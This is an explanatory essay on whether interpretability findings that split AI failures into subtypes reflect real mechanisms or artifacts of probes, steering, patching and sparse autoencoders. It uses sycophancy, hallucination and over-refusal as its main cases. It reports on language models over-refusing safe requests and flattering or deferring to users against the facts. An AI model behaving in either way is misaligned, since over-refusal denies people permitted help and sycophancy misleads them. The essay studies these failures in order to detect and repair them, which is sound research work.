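# Are Mechanistic Subtypes of AI Failures Real, or Artifacts of Interpretability Methods?

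## What does it mean to say that a failure has mechanistic subtypes?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts warrant. Suppose a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. One model agrees that the answer is 5, although it gives 6 when nobody suggests an answer. Another calls the user brilliant and then gives the correct answer. Both replies count as sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum as its example, with the flattery and the false answer in a single reply. It observes that many researchers implicitly assume that one internal process produces both agreement and praise, while others study the two as if they were distinct. Whether one mechanism produces both is an open question, and similar questions arise for other failures that go by a single name.

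*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field often report that one failure is really several. The split may reflect a real difference within the model, or it may be an artifact of the method, its settings or its data, in which case the model computes all the cases in the same way.

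### Categories, mechanisms and subtypes

A behavioural category groups outputs by what an outside observer can check, without referring to the model's internals. For example, Vennemeyer and colleagues call agreement sycophantic when the model's answer matches a user's incorrect claim, and genuine when the claim it matches is correct. They count only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they don't mistake ignorance for deference.

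*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of a mechanism from the philosophy of science as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. In a language model, the parts might be individual neurons or patterns spread over many of them, and the activities are what these parts compute from one another's outputs. The paper also stresses that the search for a mechanism typically begins with behaviour, because someone has to pick out the phenomenon to explain. Anything vague or arbitrary in the original category of failure therefore carries over into the search for its subtypes.

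A failure subtype is a proposed subclass of a behaviourally defined failure that is claimed to have its own internal mechanism. Different outputs are not enough to establish this claim, because a model that prints different words must compute something different, if only in its last few steps. For example, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a later paper from the same group, points out that a model can show agreement or praise, either one without the other. Some internal difference between the two is therefore guaranteed, but we cannot tell from the outputs how early in the computation that difference begins, or whether a common tendency to please the user contributes to both.

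Two hallucinations, or falsehoods that a model states as fact, can look alike but have different causes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides hallucinations into confabulation, which it associates with missing knowledge, and semantic illusion, in which the model has the relevant information but still errs. The word confabulation comes from clinical neuropsychology, and *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) borrows a protocol from that field in which a person who does not know the answer to a question gives one anyway.

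*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, however, uses a behavioural working definition of confabulation, which counts any error that persists across changes to the prompt, random seed and sampling settings. Calling these errors confabulations is already a guess about the mechanism, namely that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A model that had learned a popular misconception in training might also repeat it under every seed, and its error would come from a wrong stored fact rather than a missing one.

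Over-refusal is the refusal of a safe request that resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (2023), an early test suite for the problem, includes questions about how to gut a fish and how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) adds ordinary tasks with alarming content, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". The question is whether over-refusal is the model's normal safety refusal misfiring or the result of a separate mechanism.

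### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from transformers, the standard architecture of language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description that most later work follows. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3).

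Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block comes first and consists of several heads, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. Then comes the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector h that it receives. Each computes something from h and adds the result. With a normalisation step left out, one layer does this:

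h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token. Its value on a particular input is called an activation, a word researchers also use for the output of a single head or neuron.

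Because the blocks pass information to each other by addition, they can store different information in different parts of the vector space, where it stays until a later block deletes it. This is why much of the research on subtypes looks for directions in this space.

### Finding a direction and measuring it

A direction is a unit vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a property or behaviour. The most common way to find one is difference-in-means, which uses a contrast set of examples with and without the behaviour. The method subtracts the mean activation of the examples without the behaviour from that of the examples with it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used it to look for a direction that represents whether a statement is true.

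Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that two sycophantic replies have activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), with mean (5, 6), and two honest replies have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its norm, 5, gives the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two groups, so if the sycophantic replies also happen to be longer, w may partly reflect reply length.

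Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. For unit vectors, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If praise had the direction (0.8, 0.6), its cosine similarity with w would be 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the two directions would be almost the same. If praise had the direction (0.8, −0.6), the similarity would be 0 and the two would be perpendicular. Real values often fall in between. At layer 17 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Maskey and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.41 between the direction for refusing harmful requests and the average direction for over-refusal.

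A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The most basic one scores each activation h by its dot product with the direction, h·w. In the example, the sycophantic replies score 7.2 and 8.4, and the honest ones score 3.0 and 2.6. Researchers usually summarize such scores with the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Both sycophantic replies score above both honest ones, so the AUROC here is 1. If the first sycophantic reply had scored 2.8, only three of the four sycophantic-honest pairs would be in the right order, and the AUROC would be 0.75.

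Many probes use logistic regression, which fits the direction that best separates the groups. Marks and Tegmark warn that this can tilt the probe away from the property of interest when a second property overlaps with that property. In their experiments, difference-in-means probes classified about as well as logistic regression, and their directions influenced the model's output more.

Sparse autoencoders are another source of candidate subtypes. These networks reconstruct activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large dictionary whose size the researcher chooses. When different latents respond to different cases of one failure, each latent may seem to represent a separate subtype.

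### Changing the computation

Probes and cosines only describe activations. To learn whether a direction matters, researchers change it and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction during the computation:

h → h + αw

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it. With α = 5, the honest reply at (1, 3) moves to (4, 7), and its score rises from 3 to 8. Ablation by projection removes the direction instead:

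h → h − (h·w)w

This changes (1, 3) to (−0.8, 0.6), whose score is 0, and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both formulas to refusal and presents the results as a test of whether the directions are relevant, without claiming to establish causal mediation. This caution is sensible because an output that responds to a push along w does not necessarily depend on w in normal operation. Researchers also ablate whole components, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average over a dataset.

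Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the model's prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats the test for other layers and components. Because the two prompts share the same language and grammar, the test does not pick out the parts of the model that process those.

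The direction of activation patching determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two components that can each produce the behaviour alone. Corrupting only one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither matters. If the behaviour needs both components, restoring only one changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that could reach the same wrong conclusion.

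### From "separable" to "subtype"

The usual argument for subtypes relies on two inferences, and each needs additional evidence. The first is that if two groups of cases are separable in activation space, because a probe can distinguish them or their directions have a low cosine similarity, then separate mechanisms produce them. The second is that if separate mechanisms produce them, then the failure has separate subtypes.

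Maskey and colleagues trained a probe to tell over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests, and it was almost perfect from the first layer, before the model had done much computation. They suggest that the probe may have relied on surface features of the prompts, since the harmful instructions used different words and came from different datasets. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reproduces the problem under controlled conditions, using a representation that does not contain the concept being probed. The probe scored about 50%, which is chance, when the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, but its accuracy rose as the correlation in the data grew.

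Even a genuine separation shows only that the information is present. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names as a main limitation of the method that a probe does not reveal whether the model uses the property in its predictions. Vennemeyer and colleagues accept the same point about angles between directions, which is why they go on to steering. Interventions are much better evidence, but they can also leave the number of mechanisms open. For example, one direction might encode "the user has stated an opinion" and a perpendicular one "the user has shared their own work", while a single later component takes both as input and turns either into deference. Steering along the first direction would produce agreement and steering along the second would produce praise, even though the same component produced the deference in both cases.

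Two mechanisms make two subtypes of a failure only if they produce different cases of it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attention heads that carry the user's opinion from later heads that retrieve an answer, but a single sycophantic reply involves both, so these are stages of one failure. The paper also finds that a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" engage different heads, which is closer to the evidence needed for subtypes because the mechanism differs between cases.

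The claim that a failure has a single mechanism needs to be tested with interventions just as much as the claim that it has several. When a probe cannot separate two groups, or two directions nearly coincide, there may still be a difference that linear tools do not detect.

### Why the answer matters

A developer who wants to detect or fix a failure needs to know whether one detector or one repair can cover all its cases. If some hallucinations occur because the model lacks the relevant knowledge and others occur even though it has that knowledge, supplying the missing facts should help with the first kind and may do little for the second. A detector built on examples of one kind could miss the other and still be accurate on a test set of familiar cases. Over-refusal shows that this problem arises in practice. When Maskey and colleagues ablated a general refusal direction, the model lost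 more of its justified refusals than of its mistaken ones.

Believing in subtypes that do not exist also causes problems. A team would split its examples between two detectors and train each on less data, or would report one subtype as solved when the apparent boundary came from the prompts it had collected. One repair can cover two mechanisms if it blocks a later step that both pass through, so the number of mechanisms does not by itself determine the number of repairs. But a developer can rely on a single repair only after finding the shared step.

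## What would make a subtype real rather than an artifact?

A researcher who calls the subtypes of a failure real might mean at least four things. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The behavioural claim: the cases differ in their inputs or outputs.
2. The representational claim: the model's activations differ between the cases.
3. The causal claim: different components produce the failure in each group, so that ablating the right component stops it in one group and not in the other.
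4. The predictive claim: the causal difference also holds up outside the cases that suggested it. It predicts how the model will behave on new prompts, or which repairs will work.

A failure subtype is defined by what causes the failure, but much of the available evidence is about what the model represents. A toy network shows how much what a model represents can differ from what causes its behavior.

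### One mechanism, two directions

The network has two units. The alarm unit is 1 if the prompt contains a frightening word such as "kill", and 0 otherwise. The topic unit is 1 for computing, −1 for cooking and 0 for anything else. The network refuses whenever the alarm unit is 1, and it uses the topic unit only to word its reply, so a refusal mentions code or recipes. It therefore over-refuses when asked how to kill a frozen program or how to kill a lobster before boiling it.

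If we write activations as (alarm, topic), the computing refusals sit at (1, 1) and the cooking refusals at (1, −1). Their inputs and outputs differ, so the behavioural claim is true. A probe that reads the topic unit separates the two groups perfectly. The difference-in-means directions for the groups, computed against neutral prompts at (0, 0), point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Both results strongly support the representational claim. But the causal claim is false. Setting the topic unit to 0 stops no refusals, while setting the alarm unit to 0 stops all of them, because the alarm unit produces the refusal in both groups.

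Ablating the directions would not expose the mistake. Projecting out the computing direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which ends the refusal, but leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Projecting out the cooking direction ends the refusal at (1, −1) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. This looks like two mechanisms only because each direction mixes the alarm unit with a topic. If the researcher instead compares each group with harmless prompts on the same topic, at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both directions become (1, 0) and their cosine similarity rises to 1.

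Whether a subtype is real also depends on what we are trying to explain. If the failure were "refusing with a remark about recipes", the topic unit would be part of its mechanism. Kaiser argues in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, and that only what is relevant to that phenomenon counts as a component.

### When a difference in mechanism divides a category

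Philosophers of science have long disputed when to lump cases together and when to split them. Much of the dispute concerns natural kinds, which are categories that reflect divisions in the world rather than our habits of sorting. Chakravartty (2022), in *Natural Kind Realism*, defines realism about kinds as the view that kinds exist independently of anyone thinking they do.

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members need not share every property, and the boundary can be fuzzy. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, explain that Boyd meant the mechanism to give such fuzzy categories a basis in nature, in response to the worry that people decide what belongs to them.

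Diseases fit this view well. De Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that the mechanism of a disease explains why its symptoms, biological signature, prognosis and response to treatment tend to go together. This makes a diagnosis useful, because a doctor who recognises the symptoms can predict which drug will help. A failure subtype that met the predictive claim would be useful to a developer in the same way.

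Boyd's view suggests a rule for revising categories, which Onishi and Serpico illustrate with mental disorders. If schizophrenia turns out to have two underlying mechanisms, we should split it into two disorders, and if major and minor depression turn out to share one mechanism, we should lump them together.

The best-known split of this kind concerns memory. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) describes the patient H. M., whose surgeons removed his hippocampus on both sides to treat epilepsy. He could no longer retain new memories of facts and events, but he could still learn new skills. Researchers concluded from his case and from animal studies that the term "memory" covered at least two kinds of thing.

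Craver thinks the rule has limits. A surgeon can damage one kidney and spare the other, but we don't conclude there are two kinds of blood filtering, because the kidneys are two mechanisms of the same kind doing the same job. Craver suggests that we are willing to split a kind only when we can also distinguish the mechanisms by their context, such as what triggers them and what role they play, and by their history. Two attention heads that respond to the same prompts and do the same work would resemble the kidneys, so finding both would add a component to our description of the failure without adding a subtype.

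### Craver's argument from purpose

The rule also assumes that we can count mechanisms objectively, which Craver (2009) denies in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*. He argues that we must rely partly on convention to decide which mechanism defines a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

Choosing a defining mechanism is hard because causes come in chains. People can acquire HIV by different routes and end up with the same infection, so classifying cases by route separates people who would be grouped together by their current state. A language model's failure can likewise be traced to its training or to its computation on a particular prompt. Two groups of over-refusals might come from different training examples but involve the same components. A developer would have a reason to separate them when planning to change the training data,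 but not when planning to edit activations.

Whether two mechanisms count as the same type depends on how much detail we use to describe them. Craver points out that a very abstract description may hide real sub-kinds, while a maximally detailed one risks making every mechanism its own kind. In a language model, no two different prompts produce exactly the same activations, so at full detail every sycophantic reply would be its own subtype. If we instead described every reply as "attention and MLP blocks adding vectors to the residual stream", sycophancy would have the same mechanism as arithmetic.

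Onishi and Serpico quote Craver's claim that any detectable difference in a mechanism makes some causal difference. If so, counting only differences with causal consequences would not exclude any that we can detect, and when we call a difference too small to matter, we are judging it by our interests. This seems right for transformers, where a slight change to one activation will usually shift the probability of some next token.

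Deciding which components belong to a mechanism raises the same problem. The components that process the user's words are necessary for sycophancy and for almost everything else the model does. Whether they belong to the mechanism of sycophancy depends on whether we want to explain why the model can reply at all or why its reply is sycophantic instead of honest.

### Does causal structure settle the grain?

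Kaiser describes a realist reply to the boundary problem. Scientists choose which phenomenon to study, but once they have specified it precisely enough, the world determines which components belong to its mechanism. The toy network supports this reply, because we can ask about refusals in general or about refusals that mention recipes, and each question has an answer that doesn't depend on us. Kaiser also describes the opposing view, which she finds in William Bechtel's work, that scientists impose the boundaries when they divide a mechanism into parts for their own explanatory purposes.

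Muhammad Ali Khalidi identifies natural kinds with nodes in causal networks. Onishi and Serpico examine a version in which these nodes are highly connected and have many effects. They object that we can draw the same causal process in several ways. Suppose a property Q1 produces an effect when it occurs with either Q2 or Q3. One drawing has a single node for "Q1 with Q2 or Q3", and another has separate nodes for "Q1 with Q2" and "Q1 with Q3". Both drawings describe the same process but give different numbers of kinds. A researcher who draws a circuit for a language model faces this choice whenever two inputs can trigger the same later component.

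Another proposal, by Jantzen, groups systems by the changes that make no difference to them. Onishi and Serpico reply that unless we decide which reactions matter, this grouping could make nearly every person a separate kind, because people differ in their allergies and many other reactions.

In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2015) asks only that a kind be a stable cluster of properties, some of which reliably indicate the rest. It needs no defining mechanism. This standard would suit a developer who wants a label for failures that tend to occur together. Onishi and Serpico object that a stable cluster of known properties gives no reason to expect its members to share an undiscovered one, whereas a common mechanism does. How a failure responds to an untried repair is one such undiscovered property.

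None of these proposals removes the investigator's choice of how finely to describe the mechanism and divide the cases. Craver's argument seems to succeed to that extent, but it does not follow that the categories are inventions. According to Onishi and Serpico, people supply the purpose of a classification, but whether the classification serves that purpose depends on how the world is. The result is pluralism, in which several classifications can be correct for different purposes, though many others are wrong for all of them.

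### Grain-dependence is not artifact

A division of a failure into subtypes can therefore depend on the chosen grain and still be true of the model. Suppose a model's hallucinations about missing facts form one group at a coarse grain but divide into missing dates and missing names at a finer grain, because different components handle each. The coarse description leaves out this difference, but the difference is still in the model. Researchers working at the finer grain should find it again with a different probe, new prompts or another ablation method.

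An artifact disappears or changes arbitrarily when the instrument changes, even though the model and the grain stay the same. In the toy network, the perpendicular directions vanished when the researcher replaced neutral prompts with harmless ones on the same topic. This changed neither the network nor the grain, so the apparent second mechanism came from the choice of prompts.

One setting can affect both the grain and the instrument. The dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder is partly a choice of grain, so a split that appears only in a larger dictionary is not necessarily an artifact. Brain imaging has a similar problem. Haueis (2013), in *Vagueness and Mechanistic Explanation Neuroscience*, quotes researchers who warn that the apparently sharp boundaries in maps of brain activity depend on the statistical threshold used to generate the image. If a stricter threshold shrinks an active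 region around the same centre, the change is orderly and both maps may be accurate. But if a slightly different threshold moved the region somewhere else entirely, we should doubt that the map had located anything.

Two methods can disagree because they were applied to different phenomena, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a subtype is an artifact. Sullivan's *Long-term potentiation* discusses a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons, which laboratories produce with different patterns of electrical stimulation. Sullivan had found evidence that one group of signalling proteins responded differently to different patterns, so the laboratories may have been studying several phenomena under one name. Similarly, two teams that provoke sycophancy with different prompts could disagree about its mechanism and both be right about the cases they studied. Researchers can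 look for the source of such a disagreement by changing one thing at a time, for instance by running both teams' methods on the same prompts before comparing different ones.

Agreement between methods can also be misleading. Two methods that rely on the same badly chosen contrast set may reproduce the same artifact. Any reasonable probe would find the topic unit in the toy network, although that unit does not cause the refusals. To be real, a subtype must differ causally at a level of detail the researcher has stated, and the difference must persist when the method changes.

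### A hard case: nine components out of ten

Suppose that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise each depend on ten components of a model and share nine of them. The tenth component is P for agreement and Q for praise. This nine-tenths overlap may not be a strong reason to group the two failures together, because the fraction depends on how we count components. If the nine shared components work in sequence to detect what the user would like to hear, a coarser description could treat them as one part. Each failure would then have two parts, one of them shared. Counting the individual neurons inside P and Q would change the fraction again.

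The effects of interventions do not depend on the counting. Ablating P stops agreement but not praise, ablating Q stops praise but not agreement, and ablating any of the nine stops both. The two failures therefore differ causally but share a large mechanism. A developer who wants to stop both should look for a repair among the nine, while one who cares only about the false answers should start with P.

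Whether these count as two failures or one failure with two branches depends on what the nine shared components do. The model might use them for almost everything, as it would heads that keep track of who wrote what. A researcher can check this by ablating them while the model gives honest replies. If the honest replies also get worse, the overlap is not evidence of a common sycophantic mechanism, and only P and Q are specific to the failures. If the honest replies are unaffected, the model seems to have a common mechanism for pleasing the user, and treating the two as one failure is reasonable for most purposes.

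P needs a similar check. Removing P stops the agreement, but the model may start to praise the user instead, which a researcher who measures only agreement would miss. In that case, P determines the form the sycophancy takes, much as the topic unit determines the wording of a refusal, and the case for two subtypes is weaker than it looked.

The difference between P and Q also has to hold when the researcher uses a different method. Suppose the researcher first ablated components by setting their outputs to zero, then replaced the outputs with dataset averages and found that P and Q matter equally for both failures. If the result with averages holds on new prompts and the result with zeros does not, the split was an artifact of the ablation method. The two failures would then have no known difference in mechanism at that level of detail, even if the replies look very different to the user.

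## Can a larger sparse autoencoder split one failure into several?

A larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) can replace one latent with several even when the model computes all the cases in the same way, because the training objective favours narrow latents and a larger SAE has room for more of them. But a larger SAE also captures information that a smaller one misses, so some of its extra latents reflect real differences.

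### Encoder, decoder and loss

A language model seems to represent more properties than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers hope that each latent of an SAE will respond to only one. The encoder takes an activation x from one point in the model and computes a value for every latent:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function σ leaves most of these values at zero, and a latent with a positive value counts as active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

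x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus the constant vector b_dec.

Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many latents are active at once, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. S(f) is often the sum of the latents' values, known as the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps only the k largest values for each token.

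This loss doesn't depend on what the model does with x afterwards. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) warn in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that SAEs may therefore learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. If a model invents dates and names by the same mechanism but in different kinds of sentence, separate latents for the two can still lower the loss.

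### Why extra latents tend to be narrow

Suppose one latent has the direction (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and the model often produces the activation (1, 1). The two latents can reconstruct it with a value of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2. A third latent pointing toward (1, 1) could reconstruct it equally well alone, with a value and penalty of about 1.41. An SAE with a spare latent can therefore lower its loss by using that latent for the combination.

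*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) takes this argument to its limit by showing that, if the dictionary is wide enough, the loss has an optimum in which every datapoint has its own latent. Datapoints can share a latent if they lie on the same ray from the constant vector b_dec, and those very close to b_dec need no latent. Nobody trains a dictionary that wide, but the result shows that splitting stops when every ray has a latent, which need not be when the latents match the categories the model uses.

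An SAE may give a latent to a combination of features that occur together only by chance. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) describe a toy case with two independent yes/no features, A and B, each on half the time. The four cases "neither", "A only", "B only" and "both" are then equally common. An SAE with one latent for A and one for B has 0, 1, 1 and 2 active latents in these cases, an average of 1. An SAE with separate latents for "A only", "B only" and "both" has 0, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.75. Both SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the three mutually exclusive latents, although the data contain only two unrelated features.

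Ayonrinde and colleagues propose to judge a dictionary by its description length instead. This is the number of bits needed to send the latents' values to someone who already has the decoder. (The decoder itself also takes bits to send, but this cost becomes negligible on a large dataset.) A yes/no latent that is on with probability p costs, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The latents for A and B take 1 bit each to encode, or 2 bits in total. The three exclusive latents are each active a quarter of the time and take about 0.81 bits each, or 2.43 in total, so the split is worse by this criterion.

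The result can change when the features are correlated. Suppose A and B are still each on half the time, but both are on in 45% of cases and both off in another 45%.

| Features | Latents | Average number active | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | A, B | 1 | 2 bits |
| Independent | A only, B only, both | 0.75 | 2.43 bits |
| Correlated | A, B | 1 | 2 bits |
| Correlated | A only, B only, both | 0.55 | 1.57 bits |

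The split improves sparsity in either case, because it lowers the average number of active latents by the frequency of "both". It reduces description length only when the two features occur together often enough to make "both" a useful category.

### What changes when the dictionary grows

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues observed this kind of splitting, which researchers call feature splitting. They found a latent for base64, an encoding that represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger SAE had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII characters.

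*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a larger SAE only subdivides what a smaller one has found. It used eight SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The researchers "stitched" SAEs together by inserting latents from a larger one into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the new latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the combined SAE probably represents the same information twice, and the new latent should replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE instead of being added to them.

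Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by cosine similarity. They called a latent novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 novel latents compared with the one with 768, and adding all of them reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3 to it, and the smaller SAE was noticeably worse at reconstructing activations where this latent fired.

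The other latents mostly described information that the smaller SAE already had. Some were narrower versions of a single latent, as in the base64 example, but others resembled several latents at once. Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain how this could happen. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with one of each. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent it with the "blue square" latent alone. The larger SAE looks more detailed but contains no new information.

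To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. They then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

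These results show that many latents in a large dictionary, though not necessarily all, are combinations rather than elementary units. The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the parts it found leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. A direction that resembles "scientist" plus "Germany" might also contain something specific to Einstein that the model uses.

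### Absorption

A larger dictionary can also keep a general latent that fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, an SAE may have a latent for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short", because "short" has a latent of its own. This is called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the sparsity loss whenever one feature occurs only alongside a more general one.

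To see why, let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for what else is distinctive about "short". If the general latent has direction p and the specific latent has direction c, both must be active on "short". If the specific latent has direction p + c instead, it can reconstruct the activation by itself, and the general latent can stay off. The proof gradually changes the latents from no absorption to full absorption. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, and the sparsity loss keeps falling as long as the specific feature sometimes occurs.

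In the same way, a general latent for invented answers could stop firing on invented citations once those citations had their own latent. A researcher would then see two groups of hallucinations that share no active latent, even though the model might write the same direction p in both.

Dorrell derives a condition that covers both splitting and absorption. It concerns two latents with an angle θ between their directions, and it uses the second latent's centered values, which are its values minus their mean over all the data. The centered values on inputs where the first latent is off are divided by the absolute value of the lowest centered value in all the data. At an optimum, −cos θ must lie within the range of the results.

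Suppose the first latent stands for "dog" and the second for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so all of these numbers are −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate latents for a category and a subcategory that never occurs without it. Splitting avoids the problem by replacing "dog" with separate latents for each breed. Absorption works similarly, except that a "dog" latent remains and now represents any dog that isn't a labrador.

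If a model represented hallucination as a general category with several special cases, a standard SAE would tend to return a flat list of exclusive categories. Not finding a general hallucination latent in a large dictionary is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no general mechanism.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small's activations on web text and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French and German Wikipedia or computer code, and they tended to involve hierarchies. The theory assumes an idealised encoder, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so it can rule out some dictionaries but can't predict exactly which one training will produce. Still, the results on unfamiliar text suggest some caution in applying a general-purpose SAE to a special collection of failures,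 because latents that were exclusive on ordinary text may overlap there.

### Different seeds, different latents

Even at a fixed size, an SAE's latents depend on its random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

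The overlap fell as they enlarged the dictionary, so the larger dictionaries, which offer finer subtypes, are also less reproducible. Many of the unshared latents were nonetheless easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting when it fired. Its counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A clear label therefore does not show that a latent would appear again if someone retrained the SAE.

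To find out what the unstable latents are, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared under other seeds. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents fired less often and were more likely to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

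As a group, the unstable latents still occupied a similar region of activation space under every seed, even though their individual directions changed. For example, two latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as two along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). When the data do not clearly favour one pair, the seed may determine which pair the SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data, where they knew the true features. The SAEs reliably recovered features that had distinct directions, but when 20 features shared a plane, the corresponding latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

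A failure might occupy such a shared region. One SAE could then split a model's hallucinations into errors about dates and errors about names, and another could split the same region into errors about people and errors about events. Both splits would be easy to label, but the model might use neither. The region as a whole would still be a reproducible finding.

The low average impact of unstable latents is less informative about their role in failures, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured it on general text, where a rare failure barely affects the average. A latent could be unimportant for predicting ordinary text and still matter on the few prompts where the model hallucinates.

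### From one hallucination latent to two

A hypothetical model writes a direction u into the residual stream whenever it answers a question whose answer it hasn't learned. It also writes d if the answer should be a date and n if it should be a name. All three directions are perpendicular to each other. Later layers read u and produce a confident guess, whatever the topic, so the model has one mechanism for hallucination.

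Suppose the SAE's training data contain known dates, known names, unknown dates and unknown names in equal numbers. With three latents, the SAE can represent u, d and n separately. Known facts then need one active latent and unknown facts need two, for an average of 1.5. With four latents, the SAE can represent each kind of fact with its own latent, which reduces the average to 1. Latents for "invented dates" and "invented names" then replace the hallucination latent. A researcher who compared the two dictionaries would see that adding one latent had split one failure into two, although the model had not changed.

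The new latents have the directions u + d and u + n (scaled to unit length), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Each direction includes u, so ablating the latents one at a time would suggest two mechanisms, as it did in the toy network whose directions mixed alarm with topic.

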